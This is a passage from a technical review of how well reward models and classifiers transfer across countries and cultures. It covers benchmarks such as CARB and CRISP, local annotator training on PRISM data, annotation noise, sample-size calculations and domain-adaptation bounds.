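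Qwen3-235B, a general language model instructed to act as a judge, scored highest on CARB, at 76.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%, and the best conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, scored 73.0%. The top score in each language ranged from 70.4% in Arabic to 85.3% in German. Questions about values were the hardest, perhaps partly because of how CARB scores them. They come from the World Values Survey, where people in the same country give different answers, but CARB counts only one option as right for each question, so a reward model that accurately predicted a large minority's choice would lose marks.

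Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. Language models wrote 16 answers to each question in three tests of cultural knowledge, and 20 reward models each picked the answer they rated best. The quality of a reward model's picks correlated more strongly with its score on CARB than with its score on M-RewardBench. The rank correlations, averaged over four language models and the three tests, were 0.66 for CARB and 0.27 for M-RewardBench.

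This would be strong evidence against translated tests, but the published rankings are inconsistent. The CARB and M-RewardBench calculations should use the same ranking of the picks. Yet for one language model and test, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks second in the CARB calculation and 12th in the M-RewardBench one. Using the CARB calculation's rankings for both benchmarks raises M-RewardBench's average correlation to 0.49, which cuts CARB's lead by more than half.

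A second experiment used each of 17 reward models to train a language model. One of the reward models was an outlier, scoring 31% on M-RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%. M-RewardBench scores explain less than 10% of the variation in results on BLEnD, one of the three knowledge tests, when that reward model is included, and about 35% when it is left out. CARB scores explain over 60%. CARB is probably the better predictor of cultural knowledge, but by a smaller margin than reported.

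The same study offers a remedy called Think-as-Locals, which trains a judge to write down culture-specific criteria before choosing an answer. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%. An existing judge of the same size reached 75.5% after retraining on the same data, so the data probably contributed more than the new method.

### Small reward models that know the norms

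In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained two small reward models to recognise appropriate behaviour in social situations. They used language models to turn 1,629 norms from three existing datasets into 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, without stating the norm in the scenario. In one, German colleagues give someone a farewell present at work, and the norm is to open it immediately. CRISP's reward model ranked advice to do so above an equally polite suggestion to thank everyone warmly and open the present later in private. General reward models ranked the two answers the other way round.

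The training labels came from an automatic evaluator that was given the relevant norm and scored language models' answers. The researchers turned these scores into pairs for Bradley-Terry training. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers in two tests. The first was NormCompass, their own set of 222 scenarios, where GPT-5.6 Sol rated the picks from 1 to 5. The second was CultureForest, a separate benchmark with its own scoring.

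| Reward model | Parameters | NormCompass | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | 3.60 | 56.9 |
| CRISP | 0.6 billion | 3.87 | 58.9 |
| CRISP | 4 billion | 3.92 | 60.2 |
| QRM Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 3.80 | 56.2 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1 | 70 billion | 3.83 | 55.4 |

CRISP has an advantage on NormCompass because it learned from labels made in much the same way as the test scores. The CultureForest results are stronger evidence. All seven general reward models did slightly worse there than random choice, and CRISP's smallest model beat a model more than a hundred times its size.

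Training Qwen3-4B with the 4-billion-parameter CRISP model raised its CultureForest score from 56.2 to 57.6, while training with a general reward model of the same size lowered it to 24.0. A drop this large may not be purely cultural. Yuan and colleagues attribute a much smaller drop elsewhere in their results to badly formatted answers, and formatting may have contributed here too.

CRISP learned to apply norms that other people had written down. On a set of answers, human raters agreed with the evaluator about as well as they agreed with each other, but people in the 19 cultures weren't asked which answer they would rather receive. A shy German might know the norm for opening presents and still prefer the advice to open one at home.

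### Knowing what people do and predicting what they want

Newer multilingual tests also measure whether answers sound like a native speaker's. *MENLO* (2025) has 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, which human annotators compared for native-like quality. The annotators agreed closely with each other. Training improved the automatic judges, but they still did worse than the annotators. The next table compares what the main tests measure.

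| Test | Source of the labels | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Translated RewardBench (Hong and colleagues) | The English original | The model can apply English labels in another language |
| Translated Reddit answers (Wu and Choudhury) | The English original | The same |
| *MENLO* | Human annotators in 47 language varieties | It recognises native-like language |
| CARE (Guo and colleagues) | Reference answers and ratings from native speakers | It knows facts, norms and sayings |
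| CARB (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) | Language models with reference texts; students checked a sample | It knows facts, norms and idioms |
| NormCompass (Yuan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm in view | It can apply recorded norms |

None of these tests measures how well a reward model predicts the choices of a broad sample of people in a country. Measuring that requires data such as Community Alignment, where annotators follow their own opinions. A score on translated questions may not predict performance even on another dataset in the same language. *mR3* (2025) reports that one multilingual reward model scored 89.0% on the translated M-RewardBench and 68.4% on IndoPref, an Indonesian preference dataset. There is no local model for comparison, so some of the difference may be because IndoPref is harder.

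Language models built for India show that a model can answer questions about a culture well without reflecting its people's values. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones. The strongest Indian model, Sarvam-M, correctly answered 79% of multiple-choice questions about Indian culture. Its developers built it from a version of Mistral, a global model, which scored 81%.

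Sarvam-M's answers to opinion questions were closer to Americans' than to Indians'. The researchers took 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ and measured how similar each model's spread of answers was to each country's. They subtracted the similarity to the United States from the similarity to India, then divided by the distance between the two countries. A score of 1 means fully Indian and −1 means fully American. Sarvam-M scored about −0.22, closer to the American end than the Mistral model's score. One question asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 17% of people call it very bad and 30% very good, while in the United States 63% call it very bad. Sarvam-M answered "very bad" 98% of the time.

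Asking in Hindi made little difference. Across the Indian models, it moved the score towards India by an average of 0.06. No model leaned significantly towards India when asked in English.

These are language models rather than reward models, and people's survey opinions are different from their preferences between answers. For example, an Indian who favours military rule may still want a chatbot to set out both sides. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also watched people use the models. They asked 115 Indians to write short texts about subjects such as a favourite festival or food, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or exoticised Indian culture. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of text rooted in Indian culture, especially in the data that models first learn language from.

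## How much does a reward model gain from local annotators?

Training a general reward model further on local annotators' choices can make it several percentage points more accurate at predicting the choices of other people in their country, or hardly change it. The main evidence is *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026), which tested two general models on PRISM participants from seven countries. Ordinary local training raised the older model's average accuracy from 58.55% to 62.12%. The newer model scored 62.55% without local training and 62.86% with it. The older model could therefore probably have made most of its gain without local annotators.

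### Filtering and weighting

The older model is a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. The newer one is an 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3, a family of open language models. Oh and colleagues left out Americans and Britons, who they thought represented majority opinion. In each of the other countries, 85% of the participants provided training data and the rest provided test data. In each pair of answers, the one the participant rated higher counts as preferred.

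Besides ordinary training, they tried a two-step method in which both steps use the general model's scores. Let r+ be its score for the answer the local annotator preferred, and r− its score for the other answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference r+ − r− into p, the probability that the general model gives to the annotator's choice.

The filtering step keeps a pair only if p is below a threshold τ. If τ is 0.5, these are the pairs on which the general model disagrees with the annotator. The weighting step then multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by

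W = min(exp((r+ − r−)/β), 1)

When the general model agrees with the annotator, the weight is 1. When it disagrees, the weight falls as its confidence rises. With β = 1, an annotator's choice that the model gave a probability of 0.25 has a weight of 1/3, and one it gave 0.1 has a weight of 1/9. A larger β makes the weights more equal.

Filtering removes the preference pairs that the general model already predicts correctly, but weighting then reduces the influence of the pairs that contradict the model most. For example, a Canadian asked whether they were too old to learn Japanese and preferred a reply that answered the question. The OpenAssistant model scored another reply much higher, one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". Filtering keeps this pair, but weighting reduces its influence to 0.2% of a normal pair's.

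The tuned version of the method uses τ = 0.7 and β = 1.1, so it also keeps pairs on which the general model weakly agrees with the annotator. These pairs account for roughly half of the total weight, judging by how many pairs remain at each threshold. The 10% of the data on which the OpenAssistant model disagrees most accounts for about 2% of the weight.

The table gives the average accuracy over the seven countries, in percent.

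| Local training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55 | 62.55 |
| All local pairs, ordinary training | 62.12 | 62.86 |
| Weighting only | 61.13 | 63.01 |
| Filtering only | 46.87 | 39.11 |
| Filtering and weighting, τ = 0.5 | 62.72 | 61.36 |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.42 | 61.79 |

For Tülu 3, weighting alone gave the best result, and the full method did worse than no local training. For OpenAssistant, the tuned method beat ordinary training by 1.3 points. That lead may be slightly inflated, because the tuned τ and β are also the values that scored best when Oh and colleagues compared settings on the test data, and the paper describes no separate data for choosing them.

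The percentages are consistent with 2,265 test pairs, so the 1.3-point lead is about 23 pairs. Around two-thirds of that lead comes from pairs that the general model ranked correctly before local training. The method's main advantage over ordinary training seems to be that the model keeps more of its earlier correct rankings.

Filtering alone can make a reward model forget much of what the general model had learned. If every training example is a case that the general model got wrong, the easiest way to fit the data is to reverse that model's judgements. The OpenAssistant model trained this way was right on about 63% of the test pairs that the general model had got wrong, but on only about 37% of those the general model had got right, so its overall accuracy was below 50%.

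Oh and colleagues also tested whether it matters which pairs are kept. They kept 58% of the pairs, either by filtering at τ = 0.7 or at random, and applied the same weights to both sets. The filtered set gave an accuracy of 63.73% and the random sets 60.26%, so the choice clearly matters when weighting is used. But weighting alone lowered the OpenAssistant model's accuracy by a point compared with ordinary training, so the random sets were at a disadvantage. The control also doesn't show that the filter finds cultural differences, because the filter would work just as well if it found the general model's ordinary mistakes, such as favouring a reply in which a chatbot claims to be 58.

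### Local taste or the taste of PRISM?

The locally trained model's accuracy exceeds the general model's by 3.6 points for OpenAssistant and 0.3 for Tülu 3. These differences may reflect more than the transfer gap, because local training also exposes the model to PRISM's conversational style and its answers from 21 language models. A model could learn these things equally well from British participants.

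There is evidence that reward models learn which language models' answers people tend to prefer. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) trained reward models on many overlapping subsets of PRISM participants and found that their performance on a pair of answers depended most on which language models had written them. The reward models tended to score some of the 21 language models above others, and these were broadly the ones that people liked too. Learning which language models write better answers would improve a reward model's accuracy in Chile even if it learned nothing specific to Chileans.

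A simple control would be to train the OpenAssistant model on the same number of PRISM pairs from other countries and test it on Chileans. This would separate the two explanations, but Oh and colleagues do not report it. The closest comparison is the off-the-shelf Tülu 3 model, which had no local training and still beat the locally trained OpenAssistant model on average.

A model that had learned only PRISM's peculiarities should not improve on other data. Oh and colleagues also tested the reward models on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They had the models score every answer option and compared the scores with the national shares. On a scale where 100 means identical, the average similarity was 82.99 for the general OpenAssistant model, 83.27 for Group Preference Optimization (an existing method for predicting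 a group's choices), and 89.68 for models trained with Oh and colleagues' method.

The improvement is large, but the average covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. South Africa is missing from the survey data. Oh and colleagues excluded New Zealand and Israel because ordinary training had outperformed their method there on PRISM, although the tuned version had done better in Israel. Among the four included countries, similarity fell slightly in Australia, from 82.10 to 81.76.

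The comparison also has no score for local training without filtering and weighting, so it can't show that those steps caused the improvement. It doesn't show that each model learned its own country's opinions either. A model could score better just by giving all the options similar scores, because this predicts an even split, which is often closer to real opinion than a confident wrong answer. Testing the Chilean model on Mexican opinion and the Mexican model on Chilean opinion would show whether the gains were specific to each country.

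### A handful of people per country

The results differ widely between countries, which the averages don't show. In this table, "local" means ordinary training on all the local pairs. The numbers of test pairs are inferred from the percentages.

| Country | Test pairs | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, local | OpenAssistant, tuned method | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
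| Chile | 462 | 54.54 | 60.03 | 59.89 | 63.64 | 63.64 |
| South Africa | 281 | 64.06 | 61.80 | 64.17 | 63.35 | 61.45 |
| New Zealand | 359 | 56.55 | 62.58 | 62.30 | 61.56 | 65.65 |
| Australia | 411 | 59.61 | 59.93 | 60.26 | 66.18 | 65.04 |
| Mexico | 122 | 51.64 | 60.93 | 63.39 | 51.64 | 52.19 |
| Israel | 284 | 63.03 | 65.96 | 67.84 | 62.68 | 62.54 |
| Canada | 346 | 60.40 | 63.58 | 66.09 | 68.79 | 69.55 |

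With ordinary training, the change ranges from a gain of nine points (OpenAssistant in Mexico) to a loss of two (OpenAssistant in South Africa). Any one row is weak evidence. The largest gain over ordinary training cited in the abstract, seven points, is for Mexico with τ = 0.5 and amounts to eight pairs.

Those pairs come from very few people. PRISM yields about 19 or 41 pairs per participant, depending on how researchers form them, so Mexico's test set probably came from three to six people. The published error bars don't reflect this, because they come from three training runs that used the data in different orders but were tested on the same people. Tülu 3's average gain of 0.3 points, seven or eight pairs out of 2,265, is too small to distinguish from zero.

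### Why did Tülu 3 gain so little?

One explanation is that the general model transfers well because people in these countries mostly want what its original annotators wanted. If so, it should do about as well in the seven countries as with Americans and Britons, and training on a country's own people should be no better than training on anyone else. Oh and colleagues did not test the first prediction, since they left out Americans and Britons, the two largest groups. Tülu 3's scores of 62 to 69% in six of the countries are compatible with good transfer, but its 51.64% in Mexico is compatible only if the few Mexicans in the test were unusually hard to predict.

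The OpenAssistant model started with the same score as Tülu 3 on the same 122 pairs and reached 60.93% after ordinary training. The Mexican training data apparently contained something useful that Tülu 3 didn't learn, although a difference of about ten pairs could still be due to chance.

Noisy preferences are another possible cause. If people's choices are partly random, all models should stall at a similar level, however large they are and however much data they have. On PRISM, they do seem to stall:

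- Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 21,474 pairs from all the countries together. It was right 64.00% of the time with new people.
- Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, trained ordinary reward models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On a harder selection of PRISM data, they scored 63.27% and 63.44%.

The noise explanation also predicts that people will contradict themselves when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones.

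Those numbers imply a ceiling on any model's accuracy. Suppose each choice matches the person's usual preference with probability q. Two choices then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q is 0.8, so even a perfect model of that person would be right only 80% of the time. For the same rate of agreement, the ceiling is lower if the randomness is concentrated in some of the pairs. If people are certain about some pairs and choose at random for the rest, a perfect model would be right 68% of the time. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes uneven noise like this, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. Ten people judging a different type of answer can't establish the ceiling for PRISM, but an accuracy of 63% may be closer to it than it looks.

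But Zhang, Lin and colleagues reached 65 to 68% accuracy on the same harder data by giving their model examples of each person's earlier choices, so part of what looks random to an ordinary reward model is lasting individual taste. A national model can't capture that taste either, because it gives a response the same score for everyone in the country. In another of their tests, telling a general language model each participant's age, religion, location and other basic details raised its accuracy by less than a point, from 62.42% to 63.34%.

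Verhoeven and colleagues also found that, for people from outside the training data, the models missed clear preferences as well as marginal ones, which noise alone would not explain. PRISM participants rate answers from 0 to 100, and a wide gap between two ratings should indicate a clear preference that a good model can predict. For these people, however, the size of the gap hardly affected the models' accuracy unless it was extreme.

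The third explanation is that there was too little local data. The training sets ranged from about 700 pairs in Mexico to 2,600 in Chile, assuming that the participants in each country's training and test sets provided similar numbers of pairs. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, describes PRISM's sample as too small for training country-specific models. If this explanation is right, the gain should grow as a country adds annotators. The random-filtering control is a rough test of this, because it changes little besides the amount of data. With weighting, the OpenAssistant model gained 1.7 points from 58% of the local pairs and 2.6 points from all of them, so accuracy was probably still rising as data was added.

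The countries with more data did not gain more, but differences of a few test pairs could easily hide such a pattern. Raj's result suggests a limit to how much more data can help, since a pooled training set at least eight times as large as Chile's got only about a point further than Tülu 3 did. But most of the extra data came from other countries, so the result doesn't show how much a larger Chilean sample would add.

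Noise and individual taste probably account for most of the plateau at 63 to 64%, and the samples may be too small to show a further local gain of a point or two. Good transfer is the hardest of the three explanations to confirm, because its main prediction, no gain from local data, is also what a small, noisy dataset would produce. Community Alignment would allow a better test. PLURAL extracted 53,988 rows from that dataset's Indian annotators and 32,648 from its Brazilian ones, even after keeping only prompts that the annotators wrote themselves.

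### Noise or a distinctive view?

Oh and colleagues give three reasons for trusting large disagreements less:

- A small disagreement may reflect a subtle but genuine cultural preference, whereas a large one contradicts a strong global consensus.
- If some choices are genuine and others are mistakes, a choice is more likely to be a mistake the further it departs from the general model.
- A country's data can contain harmful or extreme preferences, and a model should keep its "core global knowledge and values".

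The second reason is sound only if local people's genuine preferences resemble the general model's. Suppose that a fifth of choices are random picks between two answers, and that the general model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.05. If local people's genuine preferences match the model's, only 29% of the choices for this answer are genuine, but if 80% of local people genuinely prefer it, 86% are. The method has to assume that local preferences match the model's, yet people hire local annotators because those preferences might differ.

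In the two-group example from the beginning, weighting can reverse a majority. A general model trained on group A gives answer 2 a probability of 0.1, while 80% of group B choose it. With β = 1, each choice of answer 2 has a weight of 1/9, and each choice by the 20% who agree with group A has a weight of 1. Answer 2 then receives only 31% of the total weight, so a model trained on group B's choices would learn to prefer answer 1.

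Filtering prevents this reversal by removing the 20% who agree with the general model, but it makes group B look unanimous. The low weights then limit how far the model moves towards that false unanimity. This may be why OpenAssistant did better with both steps than with either alone.

Oh and colleagues print examples of both noise and what may be real views. Among the most divergent 5% of cases, one answer about slicing a cheesecake breaks off into computer code, which is surely an error. Another dismisses New Zealand's National Party as a party for white middle-aged people. Oh and colleagues label this an unwarranted opinion, but a New Zealander who asked for a frank view might have wanted it.

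They also argue that weighting stops the model from learning to be overly cautious, because some of the down-weighted choices favour evasive answers. But the weight depends on how confident the general model is, not on what the answer contains, and a Canadian's preference for a chatbot that declined to give an opinion on inequality received full weight.

New Zealand is the clearest case of lost information. Ordinary training improved both models there, by six points for OpenAssistant and four for Tülu 3, but weighting alone gave gains of only 2.4 and 0.3 points. When Oh and colleagues varied β for OpenAssistant, results for New Zealand were best at 4, the highest value they tried, at which large disagreements keep much more of their weight. They acknowledge that strong down-weighting may remove useful information in this case. In South Africa, by contrast, weighting raised OpenAssistant's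 accuracy from 61.80% to 64.77%.

Whether to suppress unusual choices also depends on whom the model is for. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a study of image generators, treats minority preferences much like mislabelled data and corrects for both, which fits its aim of bringing the model closer to the general public. Oh and colleagues, however, apply a similar correction to a model meant to represent a minority. Raj tested a related compromise, which adjusts for how each person uses the rating scale but pulls the adjustment towards the average. It improved predictions of people's ratings for 72% of participants and worsened them for 28%.

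Annotators' own ratings and agreement among compatriots are better clues to noise than the general model's scores. A Chilean rated two answers about cheating in exams 94 and 93, an order that could easily flip the next day, but the pair kept half its weight. The Canadian who wanted to learn Japanese rated the answers 20 points apart, at 31 and 11, yet that pair lost nearly all its weight. Agreement among compatriots helps because random errors rarely produce the same unusual choice ten times. This check is possible with Community Alignment's shared prompts but not with PRISM.

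### Training in one country and testing in another

The most direct test would be to train a model on each country's annotators and test it on every other country's. No published study appears to do this in full for PRISM, Community Alignment or safety ratings. Oh and colleagues test each local model only in its own country.

The nearest equivalent is a study of hate speech, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 posts, with five annotators per post in each country, and trained a separate classifier on each country's labels. Pairs of classifiers gave the same label to between 78.6 and 84.4% of test posts, with an average of 82.1%. But the study reports each classifier's accuracy only on its own country's labels, so it does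 not show how much accuracy is lost on another country's. It also does not say how often two classifiers trained on the same country's labels would agree, so some of the disagreement could come from the training process. Most of the classifiers improved when they learned from all five countries' labels, another sign that one country supplied too little data.

The majority labels of two countries matched on 78.8% of posts on average. When Lee and colleagues drew two random groups of five annotators, ignoring nationality, the groups' majority labels matched on 81%. On average, nationality added only about two percentage points to the disagreement expected by chance. The effect was much larger for some pairs, such as Singapore and South Africa, which agreed on 74.0% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, slightly more than the random groups.

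*Whose Preferences?* (2024) made a full comparison for other kinds of groups. It trained classifiers on the fairness judgements of people of different genders, races, ages and political views, then tested each one on the other groups in the same category. The classifiers did not clearly tend to do best on the group whose judgements they were trained on. Some groups, including women and people over 38, were easier to predict almost regardless of the training data. The same could be true of countries, in which case Tülu 3's scores of 69% in Canada and 52% in Mexico would be weak evidence of whose preferences it had learned.

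Researchers already have data for a table comparing countries. The D3 dataset contains ratings by about 4,000 people in 21 countries. *GRASP* (2023) analyses disagreement in these ratings but does not train models to transfer between countries. For preferences between chatbot answers, researchers could use the Community Alignment data from Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

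## How can a mismatch between populations be detected?

The surest way to detect a mismatch is to collect choices from the target population and compare how well a model trained elsewhere and a model trained locally predict them. Without this data, a developer can find out that new users ask about different things, but not whether they would choose differently when they ask the same thing. The test can still mislead if it includes too few people or if the question means something different to the target population.

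### Holding out a whole country

A model can do well on average and still fail for one group, so developers need to count errors separately for each group. If a developer pools data from several countries and sets aside random examples for testing, every country in the test set is also in the training set. The score then shows how well the model will do in those countries, but it is weak evidence of how well the model will do in a new one. A better test is to leave a whole country out of the training data and measure the model's errors there.

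Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *GENDIS*. They collected 3,200 YouTube comments from popular channels in each of India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators per country labelled whether their own country's comments referred to gender and, if so, whether the stance was negative, positive or neutral. The researchers then trained two kinds of classifier, SetFit and XLM-R, on different combinations of countries. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the categories. F1 combines the share of comments assigned to a category that belong there with the share of that category's comments that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

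| Training data | SetFit, refers to gender | SetFit, stance | XLM-R, stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test country | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| All three countries | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| The other two countries | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

For SetFit's stance score in a new country, 0.47 is a more realistic estimate than the roughly 0.67 that a developer would expect after running only the pooled test. The transfer gap is 0.09 for spotting references to gender and 0.23 for stance. A shortage of data can't explain these gaps, because the imported models were trained on more comments than the local ones.

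The gap depends on the model as well as the three countries, though. XLM-R's stance score fell by only 0.09 and ended up slightly above SetFit's. A small general language model, gpt-5-nano, scored 0.56 with no training on these labels, so a developer entering a fourth country without any labels might do better with it than with either imported classifier.

Koch and colleagues attribute the loss to "country-specific distribution shift", which is surely right but covers several kinds of shift. One is a situation shift, since the texts change along with the country. Swahili appears in 51% of the Kenyan comments and Hindi in 46% of the Indian ones, so a classifier trained on India and Nigeria has had little training on text like half of the Kenyan comments.

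The annotators also differ between countries, and there are signs that they applied the labels differently. Among comments with an agreed stance, neutral ones outnumber positive ones by six to one in India and five to one in Kenya, but in Nigeria positive comments outnumber neutral ones by 337 to 237. Nigerians may write more praise under videos, or the Nigerian panel may have counted as praise what the other panels would have called description, since annotators often disagreed about phrases such as "big boy" or the Igbo for "good woman". Each country had three annotators, so one person's reading can decide a label.

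Having all three panels label the same comments, as Lee and colleagues did with hate speech, would help to separate these explanations. More than half of the comments from each country contain English, so there would be enough material. The imported and local models also need the same test set, as with the lane changes in Germany and Hong Kong.

### Telling a country from the people in it

Suppose 30 people in each of two countries make ten choices each, and the countries' averages differ by eight points. A few people with strong tastes could produce that difference. Treating the data as 300 independent choices per country would make the difference look far more certain than it is.

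A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating the differences between countries and between people at the same time. *PLURAL* used one to analyse an experiment in India, Brazil and Japan. Its authors had trained language models on data about each country's values, and 104 people compared the answers with those of the original model, ten pairs per person. If p is the probability that someone picks the trained model's answer, then

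log(p / (1 − p)) = country + person + question

The country term is one number for each country. The other two terms, for people and questions, are random effects. The model gives each person a number, estimates how widely these numbers vary, and pulls the numbers of people with few answers towards the average. It treats questions in the same way, since some pairs of answers are easier to tell apart than others. The margin of error for a country then depends on how many people took part as well as on how many choices they made.

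The estimated probabilities were 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, and only the Brazilian figure was compatible with an even split. This doesn't yet show that Brazilians and Indians reacted differently. For that, the two country terms have to be compared with each other, not each with chance. (The participants also weren't asked which answer they liked. They judged which was more typical of values in their country.)

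A similar model could test a reward model abroad. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing answer 1 equal the score difference r1 − r2. Adding a multiplier gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = (b_country + b_person) × (r1 − r2)

where b_person averages zero within each country. A b_country of 1 means that the scores predict choices there just as the formula says. At 0 they predict nothing, and below 0 people tend to want the opposite. If b varies a lot between people and little between countries, a separate national model is unlikely to help much. A low value is ambiguous, however, because people who choose carelessly produce one just as people with different tastes do.

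### How many comparisons does it take?

In the experiments of Oh and colleagues, local training raised the older reward model's average accuracy from about 58.5% to 62%. Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, at the usual 5% significance level, and tests each model on its own sample of comparisons. The number needed per model is

n = 2.8² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

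The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With p1 = 0.62 and p2 = 0.585, n is about 3,060. Because the difference is squared, halving it would roughly quadruple n.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but comparisons by the same annotator usually aren't. A model that misjudges one of a person's choices is more likely to misjudge the next. If each annotator makes m comparisons and the correlation between the results for any two of them is ρ, the developer must multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 19 comparisons, the median in PRISM, and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.9. The developer then needs about 5,800 comparisons per model, from 306 people.

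Each annotator's 19 comparisons provide only as much information as ten independent ones. Asking each annotator for 100 comparisons would raise that to about 17, so recruiting more annotators helps much more than asking each one more questions.

Testing both models on the same comparisons is cheaper still. Where both are right or both are wrong, the result says nothing about which is better. Only the comparisons on which they differ count, and two reward models often make the same mistakes. If they differ on a share d of the comparisons, the number needed is roughly

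n = 2.8² × d / (p1 − p2)²

With d = 0.2, that is 1,280 comparisons, which both models share. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, d would be 0.48 and there would be no saving per model.

| Design | Independent comparisons | With 19 per annotator, ρ = 0.05 | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, for each model | 3,060 | 5,814 | 306 |
| Same sample for both models, d = 0.2 | 1,280 | 2,432 | 128 |

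By this calculation, the 2,265 test pairs from all seven countries in Oh and colleagues' study are enough to detect a difference of about 3.6 points, almost exactly what the older model gained. Mexico's 122 pairs are enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more. Detecting the tuned method's 1.3-point lead over ordinary training would take more than 9,000 independent pairs.

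These numbers may also be optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that annotators are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that annotators who work under the same stressful conditions may drift in the same direction, but they have no data on the size of this effect. If they are right, hiring more people from the same company would add less information than the formula implies, and a difference between two countries' annotators might come from their workplaces.

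### Can survey answers reveal the difference?

A developer may have plenty of survey data from a country but no data on which chatbot answers people there prefer. One test is whether an algorithm can use that survey data to predict which country a person comes from. *PLURAL* did this with 500 people who had answered the same international values survey, 100 each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. A simple classifier identified the right country for 89.4% of them, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

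The dataset's preferences are synthetic. Language models read each person's survey answers and demographic profile, then wrote everyday requests, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. To repeat the test on these data, the researchers turned each reply into a list of numbers, subtracted the rejected reply's numbers from the preferred reply's, and averaged the differences for each person. The classifier was right 78.0% of the time. The synthetic preferences therefore kept most of the national signal, although some of this accuracy could come from local details that the language models added to the preferred replies.

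Everyone had answered the same questions, so the 89.4% is evidence of a behaviour shift. The shift on any one question may still be small, because a classifier can combine many small differences. Suppose people in two countries answer 40 unrelated questions, and the countries' averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each. A classifier would identify a person's country correctly 56% of the time from one answer and 83% of the time from all 40. A reward model that ranks answers to a single request is closer to the one-answer case. Countries can therefore be easy to tell apart in a survey and still look much alike in Zhang and colleagues' study of everyday prompts.

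High accuracy in this test is a reason to collect real choices in the new country, but it doesn't measure how many of those choices a model trained elsewhere would get wrong.

### Forecasting transfer from recordings of traffic

For road users, Westny and colleagues tried to predict the loss itself. They trained one neural network on all 24 of their driving and pedestrian datasets to summarise each road user in a scene as 32 numbers. Averaging these numbers over the road users gives one point per scene, so each dataset becomes a cloud of points. They described each cloud by its centre and spread, then used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how badly one cloud approximates another.

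The measure can differ depending on which dataset is compared to which, which suits the problem because a large, varied dataset can cover a small one without the reverse being true. The divergence was 358 when the Waymo Open Motion Dataset stood in for nuScenes and 36,602 when nuScenes stood in for Waymo's data. Earlier studies had also found that models transfer better from the larger dataset to the smaller one.

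To check the forecasts, Westny and colleagues trained a separate prediction model on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gives 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.811. Using only the ratio of average speeds in the two datasets gave a correlation of 0.624, so average speed alone could have provided much, but not all, of the forecast.

This test uses the raw error on the new dataset, not a transfer gap, so some of the correlation may come from datasets that are hard for any model. The 24 datasets also range from students walking across a campus to cars on a German motorway, and a measure that separates those may be much worse at separating data from Stuttgart and Sunnyvale. The clouds don't group very neatly by country, since three sets of German motorway recordings overlap but a Chinese set clusters with two from the United States.

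The method takes some account of behaviour, because the network also learned to predict where people in each dataset went next. Traffic recordings, unlike chatbot logs, supply their own labels, because they show what people did in the next few seconds. Anyone with recordings from a new city can therefore test an imported predictor on them directly, so the divergence is mainly useful for choosing which of many datasets to start from. It did this fairly well in one trial, where models pretrained on datasets closer to Argoverse, an American collection, generally predicted better on Argoverse after further training.

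### What unlabelled data can't show

A theorem by Ben-David and colleagues makes the limit precise. For a model h, *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes it as

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ · d + β

Here d measures how different the two populations' inputs are. Two models of the type being used may disagree at one rate on source inputs and at another on target inputs. Half of d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of such models. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that this definition has the advantage of taking into account the type of model in use. A change in the inputs that no such model could react to does not affect d.

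The last term, β, is the smallest combined error on the two populations that any single model could achieve. Call that model h*. The proof takes three steps:

1. On the target, h errs at most as often as h* does, plus the rate at which h and h* disagree there.
2. That rate is at most ½ · d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source.
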